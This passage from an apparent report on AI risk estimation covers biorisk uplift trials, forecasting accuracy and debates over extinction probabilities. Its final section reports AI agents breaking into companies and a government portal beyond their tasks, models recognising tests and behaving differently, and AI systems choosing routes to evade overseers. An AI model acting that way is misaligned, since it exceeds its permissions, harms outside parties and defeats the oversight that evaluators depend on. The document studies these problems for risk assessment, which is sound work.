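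"Expected deaths" normally means the average, which officials need when they weigh the cost of a safeguard against the lives it might save. If the simulated totals follow the same kind of curve as the inputs, their average is roughly four times their median, or perhaps 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and more than 50,000 with AI. Righetti values the difference between his medians, 12,000 deaths a year, at about $100 billion. Using averages would give a much larger sum.

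### The ranges and the reviewers

Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. The brackets in this table show 90% ranges.

| | Baseline | AI past both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
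| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The sevenfold increase is less uncertain than either the baseline or the AI estimate, because much of the uncertainty affects both alike, as in Gryphon Scientific's comparison of virus strains. The overlap between the two ranges therefore doesn't imply that AI might make no difference.

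Only part of the sevenfold increase comes from the effect that a trial would measure. Raising the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% would alone increase the risk from 0.16% to about 0.47%. The remaining rise to 1.1% depends on assuming that AI also doubles the experts' success rate, that it helps people without science degrees, and that easier attacks tempt twice as many non-experts to try. These assumptions are all plausible, but three of the reviewers declined to raise the figures for intent, and one called doing so too speculative.

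The reviewers disagreed more than their medians suggest, and some individuals' 90% ranges did not overlap. The medians can also be hard to reconcile, because each may come from a different person. For example, among the six experts, the median chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while median deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. One reviewer doubted the whole procedure: "I lose track of what I think as I work through."

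### The 2025 survey

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

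In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell back to 0.4% with the safeguards described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models*: AI companies would keep their most capable models closed and make them resistant to misuse, and the law would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

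The baseline risk with no new rules probably lies between 0.4% and 1.25%. The higher figure is for a world with none of these safeguards, although some companies and suppliers already have them. The lower figure includes a legal requirement that most countries would still have to pass. Righetti's 1% isn't an estimate of this baseline, because he deliberately calculates the risk before any further safeguards.

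The 1.5% figure has a different problem, which is that a conditional forecast of this kind doesn't isolate the effect of the capability in the question. OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025, years before most participants expected. When the institute asked a panel of 77 forecasters about 2028 some months later, their median was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the first survey would seem to imply. The two panels may simply have held different views, or participants in the first survey may have imagined many other advances arriving alongside AI that could pass the test.

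### How independent are the two estimates?

Both studies put the baseline at a few tenths of a percent or less and the risk with more capable AI at around 1% or slightly more, but they measure different things. The survey includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which Righetti leaves out, but its death threshold for an epidemic is ten times as high as his.

They also overlap heavily. Righetti co-wrote the survey and used its answers to help estimate several factors in his model, including laboratory success, practical obstacles and intent. The institute recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed his draft because they had given good answers in the survey. All 11 reviewers read his reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which probably moved their estimates closer to his.

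The two studies are still partly independent. The survey's participants had not seen Righetti's estimates, and he reports that he didn't know their median for the overall risk when he made his own. He also departed from the survey where he distrusted it. For example, his estimate for intent was much lower than many participants' estimates. But both studies rely on the judgement of experts in a small field with almost no cases to learn from, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, though it does show that the estimate is not one person's eccentric view.

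### Experiments with novices and experts

Uplift studies can replace some of this judgement with data. The early ones tested only whether chatbots helped people plan an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan one. The exercise had no comparison group. The research organisation RAND then randomly assigned teams, totalling 45 people, to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. The teams with a chatbot did not write significantly better plans. OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found only small gains that were not statistically significant.

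Later models helped more with written work. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* reports that in Anthropic's 2025 trials, Claude Opus 4 raised people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that the company tightened its safeguards as a result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 6.9. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 participants, biologists with PhDs planned a catastrophic scenario and scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, although even the best plans had flaws.

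Written tests leave out the manual work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet and AI (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that represent the main stages of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

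Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. At the first core task, growing cells, 69% of AI users succeeded against 55% of the others, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further on average through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely, had no effect or more than doubled the chance of it.

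The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a real tripling. An earlier laboratory trial, with ten novices, was even less likely to detect an effect and also found no significant difference.

The result is still informative about Righetti's first test. A rough calculation from the nine successes puts the upper limit of AI's benefit at about 7 percentage points, with 95% confidence, so an increase of 10 points is unlikely for these models and tasks, though the trial could have missed a doubling from such a low starting rate. Righetti specified a different trial, which would last three months and require participants to buy their own materials and complete the whole process. He is also a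 senior author of the trial that was run, so it isn't an outside check on his work.

### From a trial result to a risk

A laboratory trial measures one of the six factors. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and broke the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. The participants didn't have to hide from the police and had no wish to hurt anyone, so the trial can't show how many people would try, how many would overcome the practical obstacles, or whether an epidemic would follow. They were also paid by the hour and attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, which may overstate how persistent attackers would be. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles.

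In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the panel of 77 forecasters to convert trial results into estimates of risk. After learning the actual result, which was lower than most had predicted, 65 of them answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold uplift only about doubled their median estimate, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

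Righetti's model gives a larger increase in risk, sevenfold. The forecasters' increase was smaller partly because they were estimating a broader risk that included accidents at professional laboratories, which helping novices doesn't affect. They also didn't have to accept his assumptions about experts and intent. The same trial result can therefore imply different increases in risk, depending on what else the analyst expects AI to change.

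We also learn little from the novice trials about the people who account for most of the baseline risk. If we multiply Righetti's inputs, PhDs account for about three-quarters of today's risk, even though they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. Once AI has passed both tests, science graduates account for about 60%. If AI helped experts first, the risk could rise while novice trials still found no effect. Anthropic's written tests with biologists suggest this is possible, but they don't show whether better plans lead to better laboratory work.

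### Old models

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025. Participants had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and most of the work relied on earlier models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

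Participants were held back partly by the AI models, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Newer tools built for biology already make fewer of these mistakes. Other problems came from the users, two in five of whom never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine. People who used AI more were not measurably more successful at growing cells. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

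Stronger models could remove the first kind of problem without doing much about the second, or they could help with both by watching the user work and correcting mistakes as they happen. The 2025 result doesn't show which of these will happen. Nor does it show that current models are safe, or that uplift in the laboratory has grown as fast as scores on written tests. Repeating the trial with the same tasks and newer models would show the trend, but Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and a developer can release a new model in less time.

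## Can an estimate be checked before the disaster it describes?

An estimate of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic can't be checked against past cases, the way an insurer can compare a flood damage model with decades of records, because no such epidemic is known to have happened. A decade without one would be likely whether the yearly risk was 0.1% or 1%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model can't be shown to be valid without outcomes to compare it with, but its purpose is to help prevent those outcomes.

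Cyberattacks are common, but records of them are poor. Sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did, and databases of software flaws don't usually record whether the attacker used AI. The no-AI baseline is also getting harder to observe as criminals build AI into their work in ways outsiders can't see. For now, analysts have only partial checks, which can expose some errors in an estimate but can't confirm the total.

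### Testing one step

Analysts can test one step of a risk model even if they can't test the whole chain. They write down what the model assumes about that step, run an experiment and compare the result with the assumption. The laboratory trial with 153 novices tested experts' assumptions this way. Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

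| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the largest errors, perhaps because experts forget how hard a skill is to learn. Even the superforecasters' figure for the AI group was three times too high. But the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

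Three months later, after learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, so the median fell only slightly. Such a small revision is defensible because the trial gave no evidence about who wants to start an epidemic. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their lower figures deserve a little extra weight, but people who can predict how well students will handle cell cultures may not know more than others about terrorists.

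The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so this is less encouraging than it would be if the trial alone had caused it.

### Finding the input that matters most

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time and seeing how far the result moves. In the invented hospital example, the expected loss with AI was $36 million a year. Suppose each input has a plausible range:

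| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Expected loss across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 300 | 250–350 | $30–42 million |
| Chance of success | 8% | 4–16% | $18–72 million |
| Harm per success | $1.5 million | $1–2 million | $24–48 million |

The success rate matters most, and it may be the only input that could change the decision. For example, a rule that costs $11 million a year and prevents half the losses would pay for itself if losses would otherwise exceed $22 million a year. Varying the number of attempts or the harm never takes losses below that level, but a success rate of 4% does. The break-even rate is about 4.9%, so officials mainly need to find out whether more than one attack in 20 succeeds, rather than the exact rate.

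The same exercise is less reassuring for Righetti's model of a deliberate epidemic, because no laboratory trial can measure the input that matters most, the share of biology PhDs who would attempt an attack. His range for that share runs from 0.03 to 3 per million a year, and moving from the low end to the high end raises the baseline risk from about 0.05% a year to about 1.25%. Doubling the PhDs' success rate in the laboratory raises it only from 0.16% to 0.28%.

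Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. If the order holds, the model is at least internally coherent. They also recommend recording every assumption and the evidence for it, so that the people maintaining the model know what to revise when, for example, a much stronger AI is released.

Sensitivity analysis can't find a scenario that the analyst left out. It can also make an input look less important than it is if an overconfident expert gives too narrow a range. And changing inputs one at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. With every input at its lowest value, the hospitals lose $10 million, and the rule is no longer worth its cost.

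### Comparing models

Weather forecasters often combine several models and give more weight to those with better track records. Jackson and colleagues also want several models of AI risk based on different assumptions, although these have no track records yet to weight them by. Confidence in the result should rise if the models agree, unless they draw on the same few experts, as the two estimates of epidemic risk partly did. When the models disagree, analysts can look for the assumption responsible.

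Two models can also produce different totals but support the same decision. One might estimate yearly losses at $40 million and another at $400 million, while both show that better email filters would prevent more of the losses than staff training would. The tenfold gap may not matter to someone choosing between filters and training.

### Testing the experts

When a model depends on expert judgement, analysts can test the experts. The best-known procedure is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes as distinctive for its empirical control. Analysts mix in "seed" questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. Experts reply with ranges as well as best guesses.

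*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the two scores each expert gets. The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges about as often as they should. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true answer with a range as wide as "between zero and a billion". The analyst multiplies the two scores to determine how much weight the expert's answers get on the questions that nobody can check.

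*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts a comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens across 45 studies, in which performance weights beat a simple average in 44. But they measured success with the same formula and seed questions used to set the weights, so the comparison doesn't establish that the weights improve answers to new questions.

Ten seed questions, a common number, are too few to measure an expert's calibration well. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time will still miss two or more out of ten about a quarter of the time. If the ranges contain it only 80% of the time, the expert will still get nine or ten hits, and appear well calibrated, in more than a third of such tests. Ten questions can identify a badly overconfident expert, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*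 cites a calculation that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements.

AI makes this worse, because the answers to many possible seed questions depend on how fast AI is improving. An expert who misjudges the pace will get all of these wrong, so ten questions may provide little more evidence than one. A good set would also need questions about crime, laboratory accidents and other subjects that don't depend on AI progress.

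### The record on AI progress

Forecasters can also build a record on events early in the chain, such as an AI reaching some level of ability. The largest early test came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

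Four of them concerned AI: three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
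| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. One wrong belief about the pace of progress could have produced all four mistakes, so they aren't independent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable power to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate and far better than educated members of the public.

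Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured the formulas. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is the best argument for asking a panel instead of one expert. The medians still did not outperform the formula that extended the trend.

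Later forecasts have varied in accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. On Cybench they expected 62%, but the result was 82%. The Cybench error matters here because SaferAI's ransomware model uses Cybench scores to infer how much AI helps attackers.

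In biology, OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists within months of the survey by Williams and colleagues, in which most experts had expected this only after 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted in April and May 2026 that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR published a result already close to that, 3 hours and 6 minutes.

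Experts have often underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, but in the laboratory trial they overestimated how much AI would help novices. In a risk model that predicts scores and then converts them into harm, the first error lowers the risk estimate and the second raises it. The errors might partly cancel out, but it would be rash to count on that.

### The extinction estimates

The tournament is better known for its long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put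 the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Participants argued for four months, with money offered for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when being wrong could embarrass them. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a general outlook accounts for part of each estimate.

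The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. Neither side can therefore cite the most accurate quarter of participants to settle the disagreement.

There are other reasons to treat the figures as rough. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Experts and superforecasters are probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested them. The answers are also sometimes inconsistent. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*, Williams reports that biology experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure, yet expected fewer biological attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050 than the superforecasters did.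 The experts may have had later dates or other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself. Only seven of them answered the final extinction question.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore such numbers. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. But a state owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

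Inductive estimates are based on similar past events. For example, an insurer can predict a driver's accidents from those of other drivers in the same city. People have tried comparing human extinction from AI to the industrial revolution and to the extinction of animal species, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't tell from either whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

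Deductive estimates are derived from a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any yet observed, because the physics that relates size, frequency and damage is well understood. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

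That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. A forecaster's record on elections doesn't help us judge their estimate of extinction risk, because the two kinds of event are too different.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a forecaster can greatly overestimate rare events with little effect on their score. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overestimates every event less likely than that, sometimes enormously. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in 100, and their scores on that question differ very little. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate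 that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with a standard logarithmic score. That score also imposes an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to aim high.

This last argument proves less than they claim, because an evaluator doesn't have to use an even spread of questions. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose a habit of overestimating rare events. They still wouldn't show whether the habit extends to AI, so the objection about dissimilar events stands.

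### The replies

Hickman (2024) gives the most direct reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and co-wrote the tournament paper, so she has a stake in the matter. She argues that people will make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" hide disagreements that numbers would make visible. She also thinks the total matters less to policymakers than the precursors, meaning the events that would make a forecaster more worried, and by how much.

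Her main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing articles saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for tracking a forecast over time, but wars are common enough for forecasters to learn from, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

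A better reply is that their doubt also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they could know this. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one of their readers asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high. They answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof, and for that reason they leave out arguments that forecasters underestimate the risk. That is a respectable political position, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the estimates.

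Others say that policy doesn't need a precise number. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* proposes that precautions and urgent research are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology humanity might not survive. A sceptic can still ask where the 1% came from, but "at least 1%" is easier to defend than a point estimate, and research is a much smaller demand than a halt to AI development.

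Another reader, Williams, notes that the tournament asked for all-things-considered estimates, so each participant had to guess which policies governments would adopt. The resulting probability depends on unclear assumptions about what people will do, a problem neither side has dealt with properly. Someone might give a low figure because they expect strict regulation. That figure isn't a baseline for the risk without new rules, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a reason not to regulate. Asking for forecasts under specified policies would fix this.

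### Do the objections apply to narrower estimates?

Estimates of yearly losses from cyberattacks are very different, because analysts have past attacks to learn from, a plausible sequence of steps to model, and new results every year. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects because forecasters can build a track record on them.

Their objection still applies to SaferAI's estimates of how much AI changes each step in its models, which are subjective and have no data behind them connecting benchmark scores to attacks. Observing the yearly total won't test these estimates well, either. The range for one scenario runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, so almost any outcome will fall inside it. Analysts could make the models easier to refute by also publishing narrower predictions, such as which of the nine kinds of attack will grow fastest, and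 naming in advance the data they will use to check them.

The estimate of epidemic risk falls in between. Experiments can test the laboratory steps, and history is some guide to the death toll. But analysts have almost no cases from which to estimate intent, the input that affects the result most, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to it almost in full.

### What weakly tested estimates are good for

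Jackson and colleagues argue that the evidence a model needs depends on its use. Ranking safeguards takes relatively little evidence. For example, SaferAI's ransomware baseline is ten gangs causing about $102 million in harm a year, though the true number of gangs could be anywhere from one to 40. However many there are, a safeguard that halves the attackers' success rate reduces harm more than one that cuts the harm per attack by a fifth. The ranking could still be wrong if attackers can bypass the first safeguard more easily, so analysts need to check for errors that affect one option more than another.

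It is harder to tell whether the better safeguard is worth $30 million a year. It would save about $51 million with ten gangs, but only $5 million with one. A cost-benefit analysis requires the total to be roughly right, and nobody can verify the total here.

Weakly tested models are also useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two people's estimates of the risk of an epidemic differ tenfold, comparing their estimates for each step of the model can show whether they disagree about laboratory skill or about how many people want to cause an epidemic. A trial could help settle only the first question, so knowing where they disagree helps a government decide what to study first.

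These estimates are much less suitable for declaring an AI safe or enforcing a numerical limit, which require an upper bound on the risk. Righetti's estimate for AI that passes both of his tests is 1.05%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. If a law forbade releasing any AI that raised the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic above 1%, a regulator and a developer could use the same risk model and reach opposite conclusions, because the range extends to both sides of the limit.

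Lawmakers also couldn't use such a wide baseline to judge a rule afterwards. If the highest plausible loss without the rule is 200 times the lowest, officials couldn't tell from the total losses whether the rule had halved them. To detect the effect, they would need a comparison group, such as similar companies that the rule didn't cover.

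## What changes when a risk is hard to observe?

Evidence about a risk can be missing for several reasons. The event may never have happened, or nobody may have thought of it. Companies may hold the evidence privately. An AI model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Once everyone uses AI for an activity, nobody can observe that activity without it. Each problem needs its own remedy, and waiting for more data helps with only some of them.

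Loss of control is the hardest case because it combines nearly all of these problems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines it as AI systems beginning to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. People might hand over control gradually, or the systems might undermine attempts to control them.

### Events that have not happened

A short record without a catastrophe rules out very little. If an event has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

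upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The public has had ChatGPT for about four years. Four years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 53% on the annual risk. Seventy such years would lower the bound to about 4%, and it would take nearly 300 to bring it below 1%. The bound is the highest risk that the record doesn't exclude, not a best guess.

Other methods give very different answers from the same four years, because there is so little data. Dividing the number of events by the number of years gives 0%. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses that formula for events with a historical record, and its formula for the variance also gives zero when nothing has happened. Taken literally, the two zeros would mean certainty that there is no risk. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary event and one imaginary quiet year to the record, gives 17%.

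All three methods assume that the risk stays constant, which is a bad assumption for AI. Suppose the yearly risk started at 1% and doubled every year. The chance of no incident in the first four years would be 86%, and the risk in the fifth year would be 16%. Counting uses of AI instead of years doesn't help while use is growing quickly. If people run as many AI agents next year as in all previous years combined, the same method puts the upper bound on next year's risk at 95%.

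Analysts can learn more from the parts of a catastrophe they can observe. They can test individual steps, as the laboratory trials did for biology, or study near misses.

### Events that nobody has imagined

Analysts can break a catastrophe into steps only if someone has thought of it. Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those they have not imagined. They warn against what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to treat the worst event on record as the worst possible. Ziosi and colleagues similarly point out that databases of AI incidents are a useful reference but can't represent kinds of incident that haven't happened yet.

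Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and where somebody could have prevented it. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely the catastrophe is over a set period and how much it would cost. An agency would add the result to its running estimate of the risk, publish both and commission another story. For example, a catastrophe with a one-in-500 chance each year and a cost of $50 billion adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst with only a 30% chance of thinking of that catastrophe unprompted would miss $70 million of this on average.

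The idea for these assessments comes from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the amount of explosive and the wind direction specified. No such attack has happened, so the exercise is a precedent for estimating risks that have no track record. But the Treasury asked mainly about the attack's cost, not its likelihood. The damage from a fully described bomb is much easier to estimate than the chance that somebody will set one off, so the precedent supports estimating how much harm AI could do, but not how likely that harm is.

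Separating the writers from the underwriters seems wise, because people who have spent weeks on a frightening story may come to believe it, while underwriters can decide that its probability is close to zero. The mathematical case for the method is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues use the speculators' own estimate as the benchmark for measuring the error of an analyst who doesn't speculate, and they assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out. If underwriters consistently overestimate strange events, every new story makes the total less accurate. The total would also include the same catastrophe twice if stories overlapped.

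Loss of control creates a further difficulty because an AI system trying to evade its overseers might choose a scenario they had not described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though outside experts then couldn't review them.

### Evidence inside companies

Sometimes the evidence exists but outsiders can't see it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in mainly to a research prototype that the company had never intended to release. A risk assessment limited to released models would have excluded the prototype.

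Companies can miss the evidence too. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests, beginning in April. Neither Anthropic nor the three companies knew until Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. A count of the spring's incidents made that summer would therefore have been too low.

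When a risk is hard to observe, the remedy is to give independent investigators access to the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for six days to examine the Hugging Face incident. They state that, apart from redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This kind of investigation is much better than relying on the company's own account, although six days is short and OpenAI had to agree to the visit.

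According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the evaluator METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and investigate the worst ones in depth. Lawmakers could also make reporting compulsory. In the meantime, assessors can at least list the evidence they asked for and didn't get.

### Models that recognise tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, describe signs of the same behaviour. If a model behaves well only in situations it identifies as tests, the tests will understate its risk.

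Test results can be much weaker evidence about risk when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model takes no dangerous action in 1,000 tests. The 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of dangerous actions is then about 0.3% per task. If the model recognised 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 are informative about its behaviour in real use, and the bound rises to about 3%. Evaluators usually don't know how many tests a model recognised, so they can't make this correction with any confidence.

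The error can also go the other way, because a model that mistakes reality for an exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid. Bouke reports that Google's Gemini broke into three real systems during one evaluation and stopped each time it recognised the target was real. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents targeted real people, and AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions had real effects.

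More realistic tests are harder to recognise but can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given its agents open internet access so that they would have the same resources as a human attacker. Evaluators can also monitor models in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, and check whether they misbehave more often than in testing.

### The vanishing no-AI baseline

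A no-AI baseline taken from past records, like SaferAI's for ransomware, becomes less useful each year because software and defences change. We can't tell from a gang's success rate in 2023 how well it would do without AI against the defences of 2027.

Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only through experiments with recruited participants. But the group without AI will change too. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* mentions a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% after three months of working with it. If participants in uplift studies lose skills in the same way, the gap between the groups will widen even if AI has not improved.

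Researchers can slow the loss by measuring unaided performance now on tasks they can repeat later. They can also keep an old AI model as a fixed reference and compare each new model with it, which avoids the compounding problem of comparing each new model only with the one before.

Legislators can often do without the no-AI baseline, because estimating the no-new-rule baseline doesn't require imagining a world without AI. For loss of control, the no-AI baseline is zero, because there would be no AI to lose control of.

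### How reactor and aviation regulators use near misses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has systematically studied near misses, or precursors, since 1979. Its analysts use a risk model of the plant to estimate the chance that an event would lead to core damage. They classify the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000.

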